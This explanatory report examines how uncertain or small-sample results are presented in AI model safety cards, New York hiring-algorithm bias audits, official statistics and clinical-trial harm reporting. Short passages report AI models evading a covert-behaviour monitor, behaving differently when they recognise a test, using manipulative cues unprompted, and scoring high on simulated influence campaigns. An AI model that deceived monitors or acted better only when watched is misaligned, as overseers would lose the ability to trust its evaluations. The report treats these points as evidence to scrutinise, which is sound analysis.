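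Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual increase, and larger groups would only partly fix this. With 210 people per model, the study would detect a real increase of five points only about 18% of the time. Five such increases in a row would add up to 25 points, yet most of the comparisons would be "not significant". Comparing each model with a fixed standard avoids this problem. Google DeepMind does this by measuring influence against the flashcards, and it reports that the results were not near its alert thresholds. This is better evidence than the lack of a significant difference between models, but the text doesn't include the thresholds.

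The company also found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. It "did not see evidence" that this made the model more effective, but because the study had low power, that is only weak evidence that the cues did not work.

### How Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's verdict changed

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model designed for longer reasoning, crossed the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. At first, Google DeepMind could not rule out that the model had reached the critical capability level (CCL). By November 2025, the company had concluded that it had not. The company reported this conclusion in a single sentence, attributing it to "subsequent analysis" without describing that analysis.

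Google DeepMind had also revised its framework in September 2025 to assess expected real-world harm more directly, rather than focusing mainly on what a model can do. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold for these risks, even though it did notably better than Deep Think on a DNA cloning test. Readers can't tell how much of the change in verdicts came from new evidence about the models and how much from the new framework.

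A developer should revise a "cannot rule out" verdict when it learns more, because a cautious label that could never be lifted would stop being informative. But outsiders can check the revision only if the developer publishes what it learned. The revision had little practical effect in this case, because the company kept its safeguards for these risks on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

### Anthropic's "inconclusive" manipulation result

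Anthropic divides manipulation risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run the whole campaign with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

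Anthropic tests this on simulated social media platforms, where the model creates accounts, posts messages and adapts when the platforms ban it. The two scenarios are a campaign to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting and a campaign to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, which has had less training to refuse harmful requests. Each score is out of 32 and is the median of eight attempts at the highest difficulty.

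| Model (helpful-only version) | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

The scores for Mythos 5.1 fall within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The company still called the result inconclusive because, as the first section explains, the test appears saturated and Claude simulated the targets. Both reasons are sound, and the second is especially important because Tier 2 depends partly on whether real people come to trust the model and keep their new beliefs.

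An inconclusive result can still be informative. Mythos 5.1 scored at least five points higher than Mythos 5 in both scenarios. This is some evidence that Mythos 5.1 has reached Tier 2, though how strong it is depends on how well success with simulated people carries over to real ones.

The verdict also depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic wrote that it does not believe the model has "conclusively surpassed" Tier 2. Under the rule in the Gemini 3 Pro report, the natural label for the same result would be "cannot rule out", which would trigger safeguards. Anthropic released the model and wrote that it was continuing to strengthen its safeguards while it developed a more realistic test. It also noted that the fully trained versions refused to take part in either scenario. Those refusals make ordinary misuse harder but provide no evidence about what the model could do if someone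 got around them.

To its credit, Anthropic put the result, along with its reasons for doubting it, in the card's executive summary.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Developers sometimes apply the safeguards for a dangerous model without having shown that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did this in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it still applied its safeguards for that level, including automated monitoring of conversations and training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

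Anthropic takes a similar approach to its first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to be fully confident whether any model reaches this threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached it because, as a precaution, it had done the same for earlier, generally less capable models. It therefore applies real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty program and protection against theft of the model's weights.

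The wording of this verdict varies within the card. In the executive summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities", but after its automated biology tests it concludes only that the model "may cross" the threshold. Someone who reads only the summary could think the tests had established the capabilities, when the verdict is a precaution.

The case for precautionary labels rests on the unequal costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a model has passed a threshold, M the harm from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and F the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, a developer should apply them when the expected harm exceeds the expected cost:

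p × M > (1 − p) × F, so p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 100 times F, the developer should act whenever p is above about 1%. A result that leaves a 10% chance of danger is therefore enough to require safeguards, even though it doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers for Fable 5.1 to block some harmless requests, and its biology safeguards restrict research that has legitimate uses. Labels can also reduce the incentive to investigate further. Anthropic writes that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are in place. That saves effort, but if the safeguards fail, the unanswered question about the model's abilities becomes important again.

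Anthropic applied precautionary safeguards to two models even though it judged that neither crossed its second weapons threshold, CB-2. A model crosses CB-2 if it could substitute for the rare experts needed to develop *novel* chemical or biological weapons. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross this threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September, it judged the same of Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty, and applied the same expanded safeguards as for Mythos 5.

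The human evidence for that verdict came from small groups. One chemistry expert scored the model's help 0 on a scale of 0 to 4, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. In a defensive exercise, five biologists each worked with a specialist in language models on ways to protect crops from an engineered pathogen. Two of the five teams had expertise in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell these teams from the other three, and Anthropic agreed with its partner, Frontier Design Group, that generalists with the model had largely overcome the expertise gap. Five teams are too few to show this, because even if both specialist teams had outscored the other three, that ordering would arise by chance one time in ten. Treating the lack of a detectable difference as evidence that the gap had closed is the absence-of-evidence fallacy, though here it leads to an alarming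 conclusion instead of a reassuring one.

The verdict is based more on the weaknesses that testers saw than on the scores. These weaknesses included few novel ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only experts would catch. They are better evidence than the scores because they relate directly to whether the model could replace a rare specialist.

### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it more uncertain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The change therefore reflects a wider range of possible risk more than a higher best estimate. This is a sensible way to use a label, because the best estimate alone would not have shown readers that the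 company had become less sure of it.

The ratings have no published numbers, so the size of the change is unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in similar terms. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely", but some of the supporting claims are weaker. For instance, the company's experiments with deliberately harmful training suggest only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test could undermine several of these arguments at once.

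Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Mythos 5.1 a month later, although it had somewhat weaker evidence about this model. Its staff had used Mythos 5.1 less than they had used Mythos 5 at the time of the risk report, so they had less chance to notice problems. In one test of covert behavior, Mythos 5.1 also avoided detection in up to 22% of attempts, compared with 15% for the older Mythos Preview, even though it faced a stronger monitor. Anthropic concluded that neither point significantly changed its overall assessment. Without a number for "low", outsiders can't tell how much worse the evidence would have to get before the rating changed again.

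### Results that readers never see

Some reports give verdicts without the results readers need to judge them. Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, describes tests of whether the models could help malicious people carry out chemical or biological attacks, but it doesn't give the results or the number of people or prompts involved. Readers therefore can't calculate an upper bound or tell whether the results were reassuring or inconclusive.

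A report may omit a figure even when there is enough data to estimate it. For Gemini 3 Pro, an outside group sent about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Google DeepMind reports that the overall rate of overtly harmful responses was "low" but doesn't give the rate. If the prompts were independent, that many would be enough to estimate a rate of 1% with a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points. Without the rate, readers can't tell whether "low" means a handful of overtly harmful responses or several hundred.

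### Newer reports and their critics

In April 2026, Google added a second type of threshold, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. A model that reaches one needs a risk assessment but not a safety case. The misalignment level that contains the phrase "cannot rule out" is now one of these lower thresholds. The framework's rules for accepting risk cover models that have reached a level and models that have not, but there is no separate rule for a model that might have reached one. The new thresholds give Google a reason to act earlier, but the framework is less explicit about limited evidence than the Gemini 3 Pro report.

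Anthropic's approach had changed little by November 2026, when it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model did not reach CB-2 and tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still "low". But he described the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", and he asked what biology scores would trigger the next threshold. In one exercise, graders estimated that reproducing teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. This looks like a large increase, but without a stated cutoff readers can't tell how close it comes to CB-2.

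Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about automated AI research. The evaluator METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In September, Anthropic had given two reasons why Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold. AI had not caused a sustained twofold acceleration, and the company's models were not close to replacing its researchers. METR's estimate is inconclusive on the first reason, because the best estimate is just below 2 and the range extends well above it. The estimate made that reason much weaker by November, but it does not by itself show that the verdict was wrong, because Anthropic also relied on the second.

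Other critics have examined the documents themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses the documents' transparency and verifiability rather than the models' safety. These are separate questions because outsiders may be unable to check a safety verdict even when it is correct.

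The blogger nostalgebraist has usefully asked whether a dangerous model would have produced the same system card. This question applies the likelihood ratio from the first section to a whole document, and the answer varies by result. A model that could replace Google's researchers would almost certainly have scored much higher on the research tasks, so that part of the Gemini 3 Pro report is strong evidence. But a model somewhat more persuasive than its predecessor could easily have produced the same "no significant uplift" in the manipulation study.

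If a model recognizes tests and behaves better in them than elsewhere, its card could also look reassuring while understating its problems. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, an AI judge found signs inside the model that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behavior look better or worse, or by how much.

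## New York's hiring-algorithm audits: rules that let small groups be left out

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to handle results based on too little data, but New York City gives employers a rule for such results. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers who use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year and post a summary of the results online.

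DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the method. DCWP, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, is the city agency that enforces the law. If a tool chooses who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its members who advance. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the scoring rate, the share of the group who score above the median of all applicants. Either rate then goes into the same formula:

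impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the city requires employers to publish their ratios but does not require any particular value.

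Auditors calculate the ratios for each sex, for each of seven race or ethnicity categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two, such as Black women. They may leave any category with less than 2% of the data out of the ratio calculation. The published summary must then give the auditor's reason, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. DCWP does not require a confidence interval for any of these figures.

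*10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the 2% exclusion as consistent with the federal guidelines on employee selection. But the federal 2% refers to a group's share of the local labor force or workforce, not its share of a dataset. Unlike DCWP's rule, the federal guidelines also caution that a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

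A percentage cutoff is a poor guide to how much data a group has. One of DCWP's worked examples has 168 applicants, so a group of four passes the 2% test. The four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men in that example have an impact ratio of 1.00 because three of them scored above the median. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67.

### Nineteen Native American applicants

*Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2024), by the auditing firm BABL AI, covers a tool from the recruiting company Gem that uses a language model to score résumés. These are the results by race and ethnicity.

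| Group | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 21 | 57.1% | N/A |
| Two or more races | 322 | 50.0% | 1.000 |
| Asian | 8,438 | 49.6% | 0.993 |
| White | 1,649 | 48.1% | 0.962 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 512 | 45.1% | 0.902 |
| Black or African American | 420 | 43.3% | 0.867 |
| Native American or Alaskan Native | 19 | 42.1% | N/A |

Because BABL AI published the count and the rate, anyone can work out the missing ratio. Eight of the 19 Native American applicants scored above the median, compared with 161 of the 322 multiracial applicants, so the ratio is 0.84. The uncertainty comes from the same approximation as in the laboratory trial of novices:

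standard error of the logarithm of the ratio = √(1/8 − 1/19 + 1/161 − 1/322) = 0.27

The 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 1.44, so the tool could be scoring Native American applicants above the median about half as often as the comparison group, or it could be favoring them. If the two groups' true rates were equal, Gem would need about 160 Native American applicants for an 80% chance that the whole interval lay above 0.8, even with a very large comparison group.

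BABL AI had a good reason to leave out the smallest groups. Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants had the highest scoring rate (12 of 21), so including them would have lowered every other group's ratio. The ratio for Black applicants would have fallen from 0.867 to 0.76 and the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.902 to 0.79, both below four-fifths.

The 2% rule also removed groups with much more data. BABL AI marked seven of the 14 combined categories N/A, including Black women (124 people) and Hispanic women (137). The ratio for Black women would be 0.89, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.08. The audit prints a ratio of 0.834 for the 292 Black men, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.73 to 0.96. Both intervals include the 0.8 threshold, so both results are inconclusive, and printing only the ratio makes the result for Black men look more settled than it is. BABL AI's criteria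 require the company to supply an analysis of uncertainty, yet the public tables contain no margins of error.

The audit's overall verdict is "PASS", which means that Gem's testing and documentation met BABL AI's criteria. BABL AI states that it did not certify the model as free of bias. A job applicant who sees "PASS" above a table containing N/A could easily assume that the tool passed for every group.

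### Eight people printed, 2,440 left out

Two other audits show how the cutoff for leaving out small groups fails in both directions. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2025) examines an assessment platform from the company Harver, with about 270 applicants in the table of combined categories. Eight multiracial men make up 3% of that table, so the audit reports a ratio for them. Six of them reached the tool's passing score, as did all eight Asian men, which gives a ratio of 0.750. The audit prints this in red because it is below four-fifths. One more pass would have raised the ratio to 0.875. About 88% of all applicants passed, and a group of eight with that true rate would have six or fewer passes 26% of the time.

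The second audit, from July 2025, covers the game-based assessments that Harver sells as pymetrics. Two percent of the applicants with a known race is more than 3,100 people, so the rule allowed the audit to omit ratios for 2,440 multiracial applicants and 398 Native American applicants. The ratio for multiracial applicants would be 0.89, with an interval of only 0.86 to 0.93. The ratio for Native American applicants would be 0.99, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.08, which is good evidence that they do not fall below four-fifths.

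*Understanding Your Assessment*, pymetrics' plain-language summary of that audit, classes ratios from 0.8 to 0.9 as "evidence of bias", though they are above the legal threshold. Every ratio in the table is above that range, but the missing ratio for multiracial applicants would have been within it. The summary concludes that "our assessments are fair and do not disproportionately disadvantage candidates". That passage does not mention that race was unknown for 317,513 people, two-thirds of everyone assessed.

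### What researchers and the state found

Few employers have published an audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The title refers to the difficulty of interpreting a missing audit, which is much like that of interpreting a missing row in a table. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law.

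The published audits may also overrepresent favorable results. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers reasoned that lawyers might advise a company to ignore the law rather than publish evidence that could attract a lawsuit. In the audits Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of impact ratios exceeded 0.8. About 20% of entries lacked information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

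Gerchick and colleagues later gathered 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright's 96%, because if an audit has 18 ratios and each has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, at least one will be below it 52% of the time. Without intervals, nobody can tell how many of these low ratios reflect real disadvantage and how many are like the one for the eight men in the Harver audit.

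Missing demographic data is a larger problem than small groups. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest rates a group could have if all x unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

Under this assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in proportion to the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the Gem audit, 4,565 people had no recorded race. Spread proportionally, they would include about eight more Native Americans, and that group's ratio could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.2, before allowing for chance.

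DCWP gives employers two ways to deal with a shortage of data, and both can make an audit less informative. An auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, but Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. An employer may also use test data if it has too little real data for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase the rule does not define. Some auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which makes the tool appear to treat every group roughly equally whatever it actually does.

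The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that these involved audit quality, auditors' independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting, which performs hiring-algorithm audits itself.

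DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. If real complaints fared the same way, the agency received only about a quarter of them, and applicants who didn't know that software had screened them would not have complained at all. As in the section on red-teaming, a low count means little when monitoring misses most cases. DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but it declined to study why it receives so few complaints.

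### How a total hides a small group

Leaving a group out of the breakdown matters more when readers rely on the overall rate instead. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's users face a 1% failure rate and the other 5% face a 10% failure rate. The overall rate is:

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.95% + 0.50% = 1.45%

A developer with a 2% threshold would release this chatbot. The small group accounts for a third of all failures, but its own failure rate would have to exceed 21% before the overall rate crossed the threshold. Testing more users in the same proportions would only make the 1.45% estimate of the overall rate more precise.

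A breakdown can reveal the problem even when the small group's figure is imprecise. In a test of 1,000 users, the small group would have 50 members and about five failures. With exactly five, the 95% interval for its failure rate is 3.3% to 21.8%. This range is wide but entirely well above 1%, so an evaluator who dropped the figure as unreliable would discard the test's most important result.

### Rules for small cells in official statistics

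Government statisticians have dealt with small groups for much longer than AI developers, and their rules depend on an estimate's precision rather than the group's share of the data. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), which runs the country's main health surveys, adopted standards for publishing proportions in 2017. It withholds an estimate if the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30. Otherwise, the decision depends on the width of the 95% confidence interval. NCHS publishes the estimate if the interval is at most 5 percentage points wide and withholds it if the interval is 30 points wide or more. For widths in between, it publishes the estimate only if the width is at most 130% of the estimate. A statistician reviews special situations, such as a survey that found no cases.

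The next table applies these standards to the rates in the three New York audits, treating the applicants as a simple random sample.

| Group | Applicants | Share of data | Impact ratio in the audit | Rate under NCHS standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiracial men, Harver | 8 | 3.0% | Printed | Withhold |
| Native American, Gem | 19 | 0.2% | N/A | Withhold |
| Black women, Gem | 124 | 1.1% | N/A | Publish |
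| Native American, pymetrics | 398 | 0.3% | N/A | Publish |
| Multiracial, pymetrics | 2,440 | 1.6% | N/A | Publish |

The NCHS standards are clearly better for these cases, but they would be a poor fit for safety tests because the harm rates of interest are usually low. With five failures among 50 users, the interval is 18.5 points wide, or 185% of the 10% estimate, so the center would withhold the estimate. If the evaluator reported the same data as a 90% success rate, the width would be only 21% of the estimate, and the center would publish it with a note that the failure rate is unreliable.

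The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of US schoolchildren, bases its minimum group size on statistical power. It reports a group's results only if the sample includes at least 62 students in that group, from at least five sampling areas. A study needs about 31 independent students to have an 80% chance of detecting that a group's average differs from the national one by half a standard deviation. The assessment doubles that number because classmates tend to resemble one another. If a group falls short, its row stays in the table with a double dagger in place of the score and the footnote "Reporting standards not met". Readers can see that the group exists and that no conclusion was reached about it, but not how close it came to the minimum or what range of scores the data would allow.

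### Privacy is a different reason to withhold a number

Agencies also withhold small cells to protect people's privacy. Privacy and imprecision often lead to the same blank cell, but they call for different treatment. A complete count of deaths in a county may identify someone even though it has no sampling error, while an estimate from a survey of 25 people may be too imprecise to use even if it identifies nobody.

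The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention treats privacy and imprecision separately in its online mortality database. To protect privacy, it suppresses counts below ten for states and counties. It publishes death rates based on 10 to 19 deaths but labels them "unreliable". If a table shows a total and every group but one, readers can find the missing number by subtraction, so the agency has to hide a second cell to protect privacy. An evaluator who withholds a figure only because it is imprecise has no reason to hide a second one.

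New York's rule has no such protection. It requires employers to publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each category they exclude, however small. The Harver audit lists one Native American woman with a selection rate of 0.000, so anyone who knows who she is can see that she did not meet the cutoff.

### Which groups appear in AI model reports

Despite its flaws, Local Law 144 made some employers publish counts for 14 combinations of sex and race. No comparable rule requires AI developers to break down their results, and many do not publish bias tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models, and found that reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias had declined over time. Academic and nonprofit researchers covered bias and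 unequal performance more thoroughly after release. In interviews, developers said that such disclosures tended to lose priority unless they helped sell the product or a regulation required them.

Developers who test for bias often use BBQ, a set of 58,492 questions for checking whether a model relies on stereotypes. It covers nine characteristics, including age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. The questions come from templates, at least 25 per characteristic, so the effective sample size may be closer to the number of templates than to the number of questions. In their 2024 and 2025 system cards, Anthropic and OpenAI mostly published overall BBQ scores, which cannot show whether a model does worse on disability than on age.

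Tests of spoken language have used much smaller samples. For GPT-4o's 2024 system card, OpenAI used 27 English voice samples from a wide range of countries to test whether the model treated speakers alike. It reported that the model's safety behavior did not vary across voices. Few countries can have contributed more than one or two voices. Thousands of prompts in each voice would have shown precisely how the model treated those 27 voices, but little about how it treats other people with the same accents.

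Developers sometimes publish only a total even when they have enough data to report subgroups, as Anthropic did with its pooled rate of harmless responses for Fable 5.1. If the ± 0.73% margin on that rate is a 95% interval, it implies about 3,600 independent responses, or about 520 for each of the seven languages if they were evenly divided. A rate for Hindi alone would then have a margin of about two percentage points, which is precise enough to be useful. Dividing the responses further into 112 combinations of language and policy area would leave only about 32 in each, and even if all 32 were harmless, the harmful rate could still be as high as 9%.

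A difference between groups can be hard to interpret even when the samples are large. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will often perform differently across groups, because the groups themselves differ. For example, a medical model might estimate every patient's risk perfectly. In one group, half the patients have a 5% risk of disease and half have a 95% risk, so the model's yes-or-no predictions are right 95% of the time. In the other group, the risks are 40% and 60%, so the best possible predictions are right only 60% of the time. The 35-point gap arises because the second group's cases are harder to predict. A model that scored 60% in both groups would look fair but serve the first group badly.

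Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about how the groups differ and compare people with similar characteristics. They also warn that if people are missing from the data for reasons related to the outcome, a comparison between groups may be invalid unless the evaluator knows how they came to be missing. That warning applies to the pymetrics audit, where the race of two-thirds of applicants was unknown, and adding more applicants would not remove the problem.

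### Leaving out unstable figures or showing the gap

The case for leaving out unstable figures is that people act on them. A lawyer could cite the Harver ratio of 0.750 against an employer, even though it depends on two people. A small group with a high rate can also make every other group look disadvantaged, as the 21 Pacific Islanders in the Gem audit would have done. A footnote about sample size may not correct the impression an alarming figure leaves.

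One objection to excluding small groups is that it leaves out the same people every time. Gerchick and colleagues found that the exclusions fell mostly on Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders and American Indians, whose numbers will be small in almost any American dataset. If each year's audit drops them, their results can't be combined across years. Suppose ten audits of one tool each had the same results as Gem's. Together they would include 190 Native American applicants, and the interval for the impact ratio would shrink from 0.49–1.44 to 0.71–1.00. The interval would still include 0.8, so the result would be inconclusive against that threshold, but it would rule out severe disadvantage, which a single audit cannot.

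The second argument is stronger, because an evaluator can address the first without hiding anything. The auditor can keep a small group's row in the table and print its count and interval, without using it as the comparison group or coloring it red. New York already requires the count and the rate, which is why outsiders can calculate the missing intervals. An evaluator could also add a partially pooled estimate beside the raw count. But if a cell is so small that it identifies a person, the auditor should withhold the rate and give privacy as the reason, so that nobody mistakes the blank for a result.

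## Clinical trials: what reporting standards changed and what they did not

Medical journals have had a standard for reporting the harms of treatments since 2004, long enough to see what it has achieved. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* (Phillips, Hazell and colleagues, 2019) discusses a trial of clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots. The trial tested whether adding clopidogrel to aspirin would reduce migraines after surgeons had closed a hole in the patient's heart. Adverse events are medical problems that arise during treatment, whether or not the treatment causes them. Of the 84 patients on clopidogrel, 14 (16.7%) had at least one, compared with 19 of the 87 on placebo (21.8%). The trial's report concluded that "no significant increase in adverse events was observed".

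That is true, since the observed rate of adverse events was lower with clopidogrel, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 17 percentage points fewer to 6.6 points more. At the upper end, one extra patient would have an adverse event for every 15 treated. The researchers could have written that the trial did not settle whether clopidogrel raises or lowers the rate, but that an increase of more than about seven points is unlikely. This is good evidence that the drug is acceptable in this respect if doctors would accept an increase of up to ten points, but it is inconclusive if they would accept only five.

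Phillips and colleagues add that the trial had only 13% power to detect a difference as large as the one it observed. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, advise against calculating power from a trial's own results because this can mislead readers. For a non-significant result, power calculated this way is almost always below 50%, so it adds no information to the interval. It is more useful to calculate what increase the trial could have detected. If 21.8% of patients have adverse events on placebo, groups of this size give an 80% chance of detecting an increase only if the drug raises the rate to about 42%, nearly double the placebo rate.

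The count of patients with "at least one adverse event" also treats all adverse events alike. A patient with a serious bleed counts the same as one with a headache, even though bleeding is the main known danger of clopidogrel.

### What 184 trials reported

Phillips and colleagues reviewed 184 drug trials published in four leading medical journals in 2015 and 2016. All were designed mainly to test whether a treatment works, so few were large enough to compare harms between groups. Even so, 47% reported P values for yes-or-no adverse events. Only 20% gave a confidence interval for the difference between groups in any such event.

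Only three trials adjusted for the number of tests they ran on adverse events, and two of these adjusted only for the number of treatment groups, not the number of different harms. A stricter correction would have missed more real harms, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 biology trial, so confidence intervals would have been more useful than corrected P values.

In an even larger share of the trials, 89%, the report covered only some of the adverse events that the researchers had collected. About a quarter used a frequency cutoff, such as including only events that affected more than a certain percentage of patients in any group. Suppose a trial had 556 people, the median size in the review, with 278 in each group. If 13 people on the drug and nobody on placebo had liver failure, a report with a 5% cutoff would leave this out, because 13 is only 4.7% of 278. If the drug had no effect on the liver, all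 13 cases would fall in the drug group in about one of every 8,000 such trials.

Six reports stated that no serious adverse events had occurred. In another 44, or 24%, Phillips and colleagues could not tell whether none had occurred or the researchers had left them out. In 38% of the trials, the report did not describe how the researchers collected adverse events. The review covered only prestigious journals, so the figures for medical research as a whole are probably worse.

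### What the standards require

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) is a checklist that many journals endorse for reports of randomized trials. The original 1996 version included little on harms, so its developers published a separate harms extension in 2004. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023) revised the extension, and the 2025 edition of the main checklist incorporates parts of it.

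| Problem | Harms extension (2022) | CONSORT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No events | Report zero events if no harms were observed (item 17c) | Report all harms in each group (item 27); only the explanation mentions zeros |
| Omitted events | Give the reason and say where readers can find the data (item 17a2) | No separate item; the explanation strongly discourages cutoffs |
| Pooled events | Describe the statistical methods (item 12a); the explanation adds how events were grouped and whether this was planned | The explanation asks who grouped the events, by what definitions, and whether they knew each patient's treatment |
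| How harms were looked for | Define the planned outcomes and say how and when they were assessed (item 6a); explain how others came to light (item 6c) | State how harms were defined and assessed (item 15) |
| Precision | Give the size of each effect and its interval (item 17a) | The same (item 26) |

Junqueira and colleagues illustrate several of these items with a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide. The trial's table of harms includes a row for thyroid cancer, with 0 cases among 4,717 patients on the drug and 0 among 4,715 on placebo. By the rule of three, the rate on albiglutide could still be as high as about 1 in 1,570 over the length of the trial. Without that row, readers could not have calculated this limit or known that the researchers had looked for thyroid cancer.

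The same table shows why the standards call for reporting both relative and absolute effects. Ten patients on albiglutide and seven on placebo developed pancreatitis. In relative terms, the drug could have done anything from roughly halving the risk to nearly quadrupling it (interval 0.54 to 3.75). In absolute terms, the interval runs from one fewer case to two more per 1,000 patients. The result is inconclusive for a reader who needs to rule out a doubling of the risk, but it is enough for one who can accept two extra cases per 1,000.

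The item on omitted outcomes addresses a serious problem. According to Junqueira and colleagues, published reports of psychiatric drug trials left out more than half of the deaths and suicides. Hopewell and colleagues cite a reanalysis of patient-level data from six trials of gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy and nerve pain, which found important harms missing from the published reports. The 2025 checklist therefore takes a step back by having no item on omitted outcomes and mentioning zeros only in its long explanation. Researchers who fill in the checklist without reading the explanation may miss both points.

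Pooling can hide a severe harm among mild ones. Junqueira and colleagues give the examples of migraine grouped with headache and bleeding grouped with bruising. Suppose 1% of patients on placebo have a severe bleed and another 30% have a bruise. If a drug doubles the rate of severe bleeds but doesn't affect bruising, the pooled rate rises only from 31% to 32%. Researchers who choose the groups after seeing the data could deliberately hide a harm this way, so according to the extension's explanation, they should report when they chose the groups.

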